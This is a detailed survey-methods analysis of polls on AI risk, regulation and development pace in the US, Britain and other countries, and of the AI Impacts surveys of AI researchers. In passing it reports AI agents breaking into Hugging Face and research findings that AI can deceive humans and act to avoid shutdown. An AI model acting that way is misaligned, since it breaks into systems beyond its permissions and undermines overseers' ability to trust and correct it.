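Pollsters with no position on AI have also found low expectations, though mostly of the government. In May 2026, two-thirds of adults thought US policy would not make sure people use AI appropriately, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), but most of them were not certain, with 47% answering "probably" and 20% "certainly" (full results in CBS News, 2026). In September, 73% told Reuters and Ipsos they were worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

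Yes-or-no questions can overstate this dissatisfaction a little. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked adults whether the government was "doing enough" to regulate AI "or not", and 74% said it was not in March, up from 69% in April 2025. When ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos offered "about the right amount" as an answer in October, two-thirds said the government was not doing enough and 22% chose the middle answer, The Pulse of NH reports.

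The lack of a middle option may also explain some of the distrust of companies in Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025). The progressive campaign group found that 70% of likely voters distrusted technology companies to "adequately prioritize safety", 12% trusted them and 19% were unsure. Pew offered degrees of confidence and found a smaller share of doubters, 59%. A third of adults fell between the two ends of Pew's scale or gave no answer.

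### Rating risks one at a time

The October poll by ABC, the *Post* and Ipsos asked adults to rate the risk of several possible consequences of AI. Large majorities saw a high risk of hacking and job losses, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% saw a high risk of greater economic inequality. Fewer adults, 33%, saw a high risk of human extinction, including 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans.

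The 33% does not mean that a third of Americans think extinction is probable. In everyday speech a "high risk" can mean a likely event or a terrible one, and extinction is the item on the list for which those two meanings differ most. Other pollsters have found very different levels of fear with different scales:

- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
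- In the Politico poll in September, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.
- In October, the headline of International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) put the share higher still.

The Politico figures alone could support a headline of 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers an editor counts. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) used the broadest count and reported that about two-thirds "warn of moderate risk", though most of them had chosen a stronger answer than "moderate".

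Ratings can also reflect people's general feelings about AI. Only 34% of adults in the October poll saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, about the same as the share who saw a high risk of extinction. In the same poll, 38% saw little or no chance of AI making people more productive, although 30% of adults had told Pew in February that chatbots helped their own productivity. Some respondents may have been thinking of other people's productivity, but some probably gave AI poor ratings on every item because they dislike it.

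This format doesn't make people choose between their answers. Bryson Gillette found that 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 64% considered the risk of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways a good reason not to. At least 47% must have said both. In the May CBS poll, majorities believed that AI companies were trying to replace human workers (78%), to give themselves more power (78%), to make scientific and medical advances (71%) and to make tasks easier (68%). Such lists help rank worries, but a high figure for one item shows little about what people would give up because of it.

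### Polls by organisations that want more caution

The AI Policy Institute became known for a YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans conducted between 18 and 21 July 2023. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* reported that 72% preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* contrasted this result with Sam Altman's argument that Americans would be foolish to slow OpenAI down, and quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on the gap the poll seemed to reveal between elite and popular opinion.

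In 2026, 55% told Reuters and Ipsos that slowing down would be a good thing. That is lower than the 72%, but it isn't evidence that support fell, because the two surveys asked different questions. The institute had people choose between slowing down and speeding up, which left no clear answer for anyone content with the present pace, and a fifth of respondents chose neither.

Some questions in the institute's June 2026 survey push respondents towards caution. Three of them are statements to agree or disagree with, a format that raises agreement because some people agree with whatever a pollster reads out (agreement bias). One statement asserts that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and then says Congress should ensure that the risk is addressed. It drew 84% agreement, but a voter who doubts the risk and doesn't object to Congress looking into it can't answer the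 two parts separately. The statements also don't mention any drawbacks. Voters weren't told whether engineers know how to build a guaranteed off switch, or how one might affect hospitals and businesses that had come to rely on the system, so they could easily support it as a sensible precaution.

Support was lower for policies that the institute presented with arguments for and against. After reading that critics feared too much government influence and slower American development, 59% of voters favoured government safety testing and 23% opposed it. A formal safety review was favoured by 65%. These policies differ from the off switch, so the arguments may explain only part of the gap in support.

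The wording of the forced choices has a subtler tilt towards safety. The safety answer in the table lists cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure, while the opportunity answer offers only quicker development by American companies. The institute's own report lists benefits that better support scepticism of regulation, including faster drug discovery and wider access to legal and medical expertise, but voters did not see them in the question.

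The AI Policy Institute defends its methods, saying that it paired most policy options with their strongest objection, kept the framing balanced and left out items designed to push voters towards a view. It also publishes the full wording, so anyone can check it for bias. In 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and says the results were close. That supports the quality of its opt-in sample but can't show whether the wording is fair, because both polls used the same wording.

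Where the formats are similar, the institute's results are in line with those of pollsters that have no stake in the outcome, which is better evidence in its favour. The 69% support it found for safety review is lower than the cautious share in four of the other five polls in the table. It found 56% of voters more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half of adults in Pew's surveys. It also found that 62% of voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones. In a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) found that nearly 7 in 10 wanted the government to do more instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

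A sponsor has more influence over which questions get asked and how results are summarised. The institute wrote in one heading of its report that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but in its own results 61% of Republicans supported government-led standards and 62% supported required review.

The Future of Life Institute's survey also has sound results but presents them generously. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. People rated each approach separately, so more than a third must have supported both. Politico's 48% for a pause is probably a better guide to how many people would choose a pause over continued development.

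The survey also reports that people who know more about AI are more cautious, but this depends on how knowledge is measured. Of those who scored highly on a test of what AI can already do, 71% thought that expert-level AI should never be developed, or only once someone had confirmed it could be controlled and made safe, compared with 45% of low scorers. The test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive humans and can act to avoid being shut down, which are findings that safety researchers have publicised, so it partly measured whether people had been following those researchers. When people rated their own knowledge, 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group.

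### How AI ranks among voters' concerns

Very few Americans who expect a catastrophe from AI treat it as a leading political issue. In a survey by the magazine *The Argument*, which Jain describes, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in thirteen of those who thought extinction was likely.

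Prompted questions from the same months give a very different impression. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll in which 40% of voters called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation and another 37% called it very urgent. Both results can be true because the Fox voters judged AI by itself, while those in *The Argument*'s poll weighed it against every other issue and could give only two.

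AP-NORC's September poll also asked people to rate goals one by one. Large majorities rated human control and protecting workers as highly important, most adults said the same of growing the economy and limiting AI's harm to the environment, and about half said so of promoting innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times. Respondents could call all of these goals highly important without deciding which to put first when they conflict.

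People can sincerely fear AI and still rank it below other issues. They may put first the problems that affect them now, or those they think a politician can fix. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

It may also have changed since the spring. *The Argument* finished its interviews a month before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. In June, 74% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute said AI would become a more important political issue. By late September, 69% of adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Jain, who directs political data at *The Argument*, compares AI to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. He says polls had shown that ending Roe was unpopular, but did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until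 it happened.

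## Public opinion outside the United States

Britons are about as likely as Americans to say that AI is moving too fast. In December 2025, 65% of British adults said so in Diffusion's *UK Compass*, compared with 64% of Americans in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll. It is harder to tell how common this view is in other countries because the large international surveys focus on trust, worry and regulation rather than pace. They show that Americans are among the people most worried about AI in the world and have unusually little trust in their own government to regulate it.

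### Britain

Diffusion, which tests political messages about AI, ran its survey with the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults. Diffusion reports a margin of error of 2.7 points, which implies an effective sample of only about 1,300. Much of this reduction probably comes from interviewing extra Black British and South-East Asian adults and voters in marginal constituencies, then weighting them down. The margin of error on the difference between the British and American polls is about 4 points, so the one-point gap could easily be due to chance.

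In Diffusion's full report, *UK AI Compass*, only 10% of the same adults were confident in voluntary industry guidelines, while 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 78% wanted Britain's AI Security Institute to have real powers. The 10% figure is more relevant to the claim about safeguards than the 65% figure, because it measures confidence in a kind of protection that companies already offer.

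ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), worked with YouGov on an earlier poll. YouGov questioned 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025, and TIME covered the poll in an article by Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives the support for each policy, including:

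- 87% for a safety regime for AI development
- 82% for mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI institute
- 73% for halting the quick development of superintelligence
- 60% for prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans.

Like American voters, Britons favored safeguards more than a ban on smarter-than-human AI. At least 27% of British adults must have supported the safety regime but not the ban.

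ControlAI sums up each policy in a few words and says respondents compared the "current unregulated approach" with government supervision "designed to prevent potential dangers". If YouGov's question used similar terms, it mentioned a benefit of supervision but no drawback, as some of the AI Policy Institute's questions did.

A survey with a stronger sample also found wide support for regulation. In November 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 3,513 people through a probability panel. They took care to include people whom surveys often miss, such as those with low digital skills or low incomes (Ada Lovelace Institute, *How do people feel about AI?*, 2025). Of those surveyed, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from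 62% in 2023 (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025).

Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reports that nearly nine in ten people thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to halt products that pose a risk of serious harm. It also reports that more than 75% wanted the government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, to oversee AI safety. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that 58% of respondents to the survey wanted an independent regulator to ensure AI is used safely.

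These answers show what people want from regulation, but not whether they think present protections are inadequate.

In December 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute published further polling, in which people put fairness and safety ahead of economic gains or faster development. TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* adds that 84% feared the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. The institute's Parker (2025) argues in *Great (public) expectations* that the public wants stricter controls than the government does, and notes that Labour promised binding regulation before the 2024 election. People can distrust ministers and still support a stronger AI Security Institute, since those who expect ministers to side with companies may want testers to have legal powers.

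In September 2026, after that summer's incidents, Opinium found that 69% of British adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. It also found that 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and 18% wanted to stop development altogether. The 37% is the closest British figure to a measure of the belief that safety is not keeping pace, because those respondents wanted development to continue only once safeguards were stronger.

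General attitudes had shifted only slightly before the summer. The share of adults who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. Deltapoll interviewed 2,055 adults for the 2026 figure. If the 2023 sample was about as large, a 4-point change is close to what chance could produce.

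Britons, like Americans, worry about AI but use it regularly. About half use it every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. In another YouGov poll, 59% had an unfavourable view of AI companies, but people who used AI more had better opinions of them (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). Use may improve people's opinions, or people who dislike the companies may avoid their products. Nearly a quarter of adults told Opinium that recent warnings had made them use AI less or stop using it.

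### Surveys covering many countries

The international survey question closest to the safeguards claim is in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. It asked whether current laws and regulation were adequate to make AI use safe, and 43% of respondents thought they were, according to Jersey Finance's *Tension Between AI benefits, Risks & Highlights a ‘Governance Gap’*. The other 57% includes people who were neutral or unsure as well as those who thought the laws were inadequate.

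Two other surveys asked about trust in regulators: Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) and the 2025 Ipsos AI Monitor, *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*.

| Survey | Countries and dates | Sample | Closest question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | More than 48,000 people, online | Are current laws and regulation adequate to make AI use safe? | 43% yes |
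| Pew Research Center | 25 countries, spring 2025 | Probability samples, mostly by telephone or in person | Do you trust your own country to regulate AI effectively? | Median of 55% yes |
| Ipsos | 30 countries, 2025 | Mostly online panels | Do you trust your government to regulate AI? | Average of 54% yes |

Pew's median is the result for the middle country when all 25 are ranked, and Ipsos's average weights every country equally. Kenya therefore counts as much as India in Pew's figure, which describes a typical country rather than the world's population. All three surveys predate the break-ins of 2026.

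Ipsos found less trust in companies than in governments, with 48% of respondents trusting that companies using AI would protect their personal data. That question is about privacy, though, and someone who trusts a company with their data may not trust it to test a dangerous model.

Americans stand out in both trust surveys. Pew Research Center found that 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. *Public Opinion*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that an average of 54% trusted their own government, the same figure as Ipsos. American trust was the lowest of any country at 31%, compared with 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. The two American figures are 13 points apart, perhaps partly because people find it easier to trust their country than its government.

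Americans are also more worried about AI than people in most of the other countries Pew surveyed. Across all 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 42% were equally concerned and excited. About half of people in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned. Brazil's inclusion shows that high concern is not limited to rich countries. The mainly excited were not the largest group in any country.

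In January and February 2023, researchers surveyed 9,350 people in ten European countries and 4,000 in the United States. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* reports broad agreement in both places that AI needs careful management. Few people would disagree with that, so the result doesn't show how much regulation Europeans want or whether they think existing regulation is enough.

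### India

Indians trust their country to regulate AI far more than Americans trust theirs. In Pew's face-to-face interviews in India, 89% of those asked trusted the country to regulate AI effectively, but only 14% of Indian adults had heard or read a lot about AI. Most of the people who expressed trust must therefore have little information about AI, and their trust probably reflects their opinion of the government in general more than of its AI policy.

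Despite Indians' trust in their government, people who were mainly excited about AI were not the largest group in India or in any of the other 24 countries surveyed. An Indian who expects the government to handle AI well may still think the technology is dangerous, and a question about trust doesn't measure that.

Online surveys in India don't represent the whole population, because people who join online panels are more likely to live in cities, have more education and use AI. The problem affects other countries too. Across the 47 countries in the Melbourne study, 66% of respondents said they intentionally used AI with some regularity. A few months later, Pew found that a median of 14% of adults across its 25 countries had heard nothing about AI. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, but the Melbourne respondents were probably more familiar with AI than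 the general populations of their countries.

### China

Pew's 25-country survey did not include China, so the Chinese results come mainly from online samples. In the 2024 edition of the Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share of any country surveyed. An earlier edition of the Melbourne study, published in 2023, covered 17 countries. It found that most respondents in China and India thought existing safeguards were adequate, while few did in Japan and South Korea.

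Chinese respondents' satisfaction with safeguards may partly reflect differences in law, since China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Respondents may also be reluctant to call the laws inadequate, because doing so criticises the government and they may doubt that their answers will stay anonymous. Praising an AI product carries less risk, so the Ipsos result is easier to take at face value than answers about regulation.

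Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. They give half the sample three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "the government cannot keep AI safe". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group agrees with 1.6 on average and the second with 1.9, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. Even with 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error could be around 8 points. But comparing the result with answers to a direct question would show how far people were holding back.

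Without such a test, high trust in Chinese regulation could be sincere, cautious or both. There is fairly good evidence that online, mostly urban Chinese people like AI products, but it doesn't show whether they think safety measures are keeping up.

### Why countries are hard to compare

Translation can change what a question is about. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so people asked about AI safety may think of data protection or national security. "Regulation" can mean a statute in one country and a minister's instructions in another.

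Agreement bias is also stronger in some countries than in others. Suppose half of the people in two countries believe that current laws are adequate, but a fifth of people in the second country agree with every statement. The second country's result will be 60% (20% plus half of the other 80%), 10 points higher than the first's, even though opinion is the same in both. Researchers can check for this by also asking some respondents whether they agree that current laws are *in*adequate. If 60% agree with that too, agreement bias is inflating both results.

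Ipsos found that, on average across the 30 countries it surveyed, 52% of people said AI products excited them and 53% said AI made them nervous, so at least 5% said both. A person can reasonably feel both, so it is hard to tell whether these respondents had mixed feelings or just tend to agree with survey statements.

Awareness of AI varies just as much: the share who had heard or read a lot about it ranged from 12% in Kenya to 53% in Japan. People who know little about AI may answer from their general view of technology or the economy. Ipsos found that excitement about AI seemed tied to economic outlook, so positive views of AI in countries where living standards are rising quickly may be part of a wider optimism.

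Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares several of these surveys and finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their governments to regulate it. People in Europe and North America are more sceptical. Because the surveys agree, the pattern is less likely to come from one pollster's sample, but surveys that share a weakness, such as reliance on online panels, can all be wrong in the same direction. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn that results also depend heavily on how researchers frame questions, whom they sample and when they ask.

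### Findings that hold up

Pew found no country where people who are mainly excited about AI were the largest group, and this result is hard to attribute to survey error. Pew asked the same question everywhere and used probability samples, so translation problems or respondents' tendency to agree would have had to hide widespread enthusiasm in many countries. Other surveys, with different questions and sampling methods, also find that Americans have low trust in their government's ability to regulate AI. Small differences between countries and exact rankings are much less reliable.

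Comparisons within a country avoid many of the problems of comparing countries, because the same people answer in the same language. In Britain, surveys by organisations with different aims found that people prefer outside oversight to company self-regulation, and Americans showed a similar preference. The close match between British and American views on the pace of AI is also believable, but it may not extend to countries with different languages, news and politics.

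The international evidence is weakest on whether safety measures are adequate. Fewer than half of the people in the Melbourne study thought current laws made AI use safe, but this does not show that most believed safety had fallen behind AI progress.

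## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers agree far more about safety research than about speed. In the December 2024 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), 72% of respondents wanted more AI safety research, but they were evenly split on pace, with 34% preferring faster progress and 34% slower. AI Impacts published these results, the newest in the series, in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, so the results are hard to generalize to the rest.

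### How the survey works

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited recent authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, and invited everyone whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the wider list did not noticeably change the opinions expressed.

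For the 2024 wave, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that 2,052 people replied. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. (It describes this wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents.)

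Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* how the team tries to avoid attracting only people who worry about AI. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents about $50 each. Before the launch, it also had test respondents explain aloud how they understood each question.

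AI Impacts gives most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so that it can cover more subjects without a longer questionnaire. It also runs split-sample experiments, in which different random groups get different versions of the same question. A random subgroup still represents the respondents as a whole, but a question that went to 5% of the 2023 respondents would have only about 140 answers and a margin of error of about 8 points.

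Almost all the questions in the 2023 survey were the same as in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Over the years, the team has made small edits to keep descriptions accurate and has added new questions.

### Whether safety research should have more priority

AI Impacts directly asks researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now, with five possible answers from "much less" to "much more". It defines safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. Its examples include making machine-learning systems easier to interpret and studying long-term threats to humanity's existence.

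| Wave | Publication venues | Respondents | Wanted more or much more priority for safety research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Two | 352 | 47% |
| 2022 | Two | 738 | 69% |
| 2023 | Six | 2,778 | about 70% |
| 2024 | Six | 1,580 | 72% |

The 2016 figure comes from *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and the 2022 figure from *2022 ai expert survey results*. The 2023 figure comes from DailyAI, a news site that quoted AI Impacts' own summary, and the 2024 figure from Portfolio.

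Nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT was released, because AI Impacts finished collecting the 2022 answers that summer. A rise of 22 points is unlikely to be due to chance, even if only 100 people saw the question in 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also reports a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, in which 68% wanted safety to be prioritized more. That survey described safety differently, including making systems more robust and trustworthy, so the high level of support does not depend on AI Impacts' wording.

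The share has hardly moved since 2022, rising from 70% to 72%. That rise could be chance, because the margin of error on the change would be about 2.8 points even if every respondent in the last two waves had answered the question. Strength of feeling may have changed more. AI Impacts said in its summary of the 2023 results that the share choosing "much more" was well above its 2016 level.

The question compares the priority researchers want safety research to have with the priority society gives it at the time, so opinions can change while the result stays steady. Someone who wanted safety research to have more priority in 2022, and then saw its priority rise, could have answered "about the same" in 2024. If safety research did gain priority between those years, the priority researchers wanted it to have must have risen too, because the share wanting more did not fall.

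Respondents who want more safety research may have different dangers in mind. Portfolio lists the scenarios for the next thirty years that respondents in 2024 thought deserved substantial or extreme concern:

- 83% chose AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes.
- 77% chose large-scale manipulation of public opinion.
- Between 69% and 72% chose each of three others: dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and worsening inequality.
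- 46% chose powerful AI with badly set goals.

Alignment research addresses the last of these directly, but it would do little about inequality or a ruler who uses an aligned system for surveillance. The 72% therefore shows broad support for more work on AI's risks, but not that researchers agree on which work should come first. It also does not show that most researchers consider present safeguards inadequate.

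### Whether faster or slower progress would be better

AI Impacts also asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 35% chose somewhat or much slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% somewhat or much faster progress, according to Grace and colleagues. Portfolio reports that 34% chose slower progress in 2024, 29% the current speed and 34% faster progress. The 2024 figures add up to 97%, and rounding three numbers would not produce a gap that large, so the apparent fall in support for faster progress may not be real.

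The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. With 500 answers in each wave, the margin of error on that change would be about 3 points. Overall support for slower progress did not grow, so the change is mostly in how much slower its supporters want progress to be.

Most American adults say AI is moving too fast, while only about a third of these researchers preferred a slower pace. The two results differ less than they seem to, because an American who says "too fast" may be thinking of jobs or schools, whereas the researchers were considering humanity's future as a whole. The researchers were also asked about the "global" pace, so they had no reason to oppose a slowdown for fear that rivals would continue. They might be even less willing to support one company or country slowing down alone.

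Since 72% of respondents wanted more safety research and only 34% wanted slower progress, at least 38% wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress. As in the American polls, support for safety does not measure support for a slowdown.

These answers may also be out of date. AI Impacts collected them in December 2024, well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a different survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

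Most AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2023 said their field had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 65% said this in 2016, while 24% saw no difference and 11% said the first half was faster. Respondents may remember recent advances more easily than older ones, and they were judging only progress in AI, not progress in safety.

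Their forecasts have moved in the same direction. AI Impacts asks when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast in the 2016 survey gave this a 50% chance by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. In effect, the time researchers allowed for safety research to prepare for such systems fell from 38 years in 2022 to 18 in 2024.

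### Estimates of catastrophic risk

In the best-known ESPAI question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers in 2023. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

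The doubling of the median exaggerates the change, since the mean rose by only about 2 points. The median is the middle answer, and people usually give probabilities in round numbers, such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so a few changed answers can move it from one round number to the next. If 49% of respondents say 10% or more and the next 2% say 5%, the median is 5%. If those 2% switch to 10%, the median doubles.

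AI Impacts asks this question in three versions. In the combined 2024 answers, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, which is close to that tipping point, and 26% gave at least 25%. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the version. Concern probably grew, but much less than the medians suggest.

Some of these estimates come from optimists. In 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

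Answers varied widely, with a quarter of the 2024 respondents putting the risk at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". That is a fair description of the probabilities, but respondents agreed more about safety research. Nearly three-quarters wanted more work on reducing the risk, a position that a researcher who puts the risk at 2% and one who puts it at 20% could both hold.

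### What a low response rate leaves open

A reader commenting on the 2023 results under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI's risks and may never have opened the survey. The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to about 10% in 2024, so this kind of bias could be larger in the newest results.

The possible error is easy to calculate. If r is the response rate, s the share of respondents who hold a view and u the share of non-respondents who hold it, the share among everyone is:

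r × s + (1 − r) × u

For the 2024 wave, the response rate r is 2,052 divided by 19,874, or 10.3%. Among respondents, 51% put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. The share among everyone contacted would be about 5% (10.3% of 51%) if no non-respondent agreed with them, and about 95% if every non-respondent did. Without an assumption about non-respondents, the survey shows only that the share lies between those two figures.

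AI Impacts invited some people by mistake, and they accounted for 23% of the responses. If they made up about the same share of the invitation list, the response rate among the intended researchers was still about 10%.

Non-respondents almost certainly don't all agree, so it is more useful to ask how much their views would have to differ from respondents' views to overturn a result. Among respondents, 72% supported more safety research. For support among all the researchers on the list to be only 50%, support among non-respondents would have to be about 47%, roughly 25 points lower than among respondents. That gap would require supporters to be about 2.6 times as likely to reply as the other researchers.

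The finding that about half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe is much more sensitive to who replied. If researchers with that view were 1.5 times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be 41%. If they were twice as likely, it would be 34%.

Strong self-selection can produce large differences in survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard University that answered an adapted version of the extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of this risk. It also differed from the researchers in other ways and answered more than two years later, so self-selection explains only part of the gap. ESPAI's invitation is vague to prevent this kind of selection.

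### How far AI Impacts' checks narrow the problem

The AI Impacts team has looked for several kinds of participation bias, mainly in the 2023 data. People with little concern about AI might start the survey and leave when they reach the questions on extinction, but very few could have done so, because 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace calculates that even if the least concerned people had left or skipped the extinction question, the median estimate in 2023 would still have been 5%.

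People could also leave after seeing the questions, and about 15% of those who looked at them left without answering any. But only the third page mentions extinction, and Grace thinks many of these people left before reaching it.

Safety specialists are probably more likely to take part than other researchers, as AI Impacts acknowledges. To estimate how many there could be, the team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3% called it a particular interest. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, removing them from the 2023 results would still leave support at about 67%, so an excess of specialists can't account for the majority.

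The team also looked at respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought. These people are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about AI, and their median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This makes it less likely that worried researchers raised the 2023 median by replying more often. Grace does not report a similar check for the safety-research question, and the 10% median in 2024 is more sensitive to small changes in who replies.

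Grace also knows of a few researchers who declined to take part because of their views, and she mentions a tiny informal poll that suggested this might be true of about 10% of non-respondents. In 2023 that would have been 8.5% of everyone on the list. If all of them opposed more safety research and everyone else resembled the respondents, support would fall from 70% to 64%.

Differences in participation between demographic groups matter less. Women took part at 66% of the average rate in 2023, but they made up about one in ten of the researchers on the list. If women's support for a policy differed from men's by 10 points, their lower participation would shift the overall result by about a third of a point. People who studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation makes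 researchers look slightly less worried than they are.

Grace also argues that the response rate is not unusually low. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This shows that AI Impacts' response rate was normal, but not that the people who replied are typical, because the respondents to other surveys with the same rate may not be typical either.

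None of these checks measures what the non-respondents think. The demographic comparison uses facts about them, such as their sex and where they studied, and the other checks use the answers of people who took part. AI Impacts could learn more by choosing a few hundred non-respondents at random, offering them much more money to complete a very short questionnaire, and comparing their answers with the original results. With 200 replies, the margin of error would be about 7 points, small enough to detect a gap of 25 points, although some people would still refuse.

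Even without such a test, it is likely that most researchers on the list support more safety research. The biases that AI Impacts has measured are far too small to produce this majority, and a separate survey with different wording found nearly the same level of support. The evidence is much weaker for any precise estimate of how many researchers see a serious risk of extinction.

### Criticisms of the questions and the sample

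Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey, arguing that the wording of its questions about extinction promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. The article discussed the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and is increasingly concerned with AI. The movement's critics say its focus on speculative futures distracts from present harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to workers' rights.

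Grace replies that extinction is only one of the survey's subjects, and that half of respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. But respondents who have to enter a probability of extinction must think about it, and may give a number without having had a view beforehand. Portfolio reports that when a University College London survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. An open question measures which concerns come to mind first, so the two results don't conflict.

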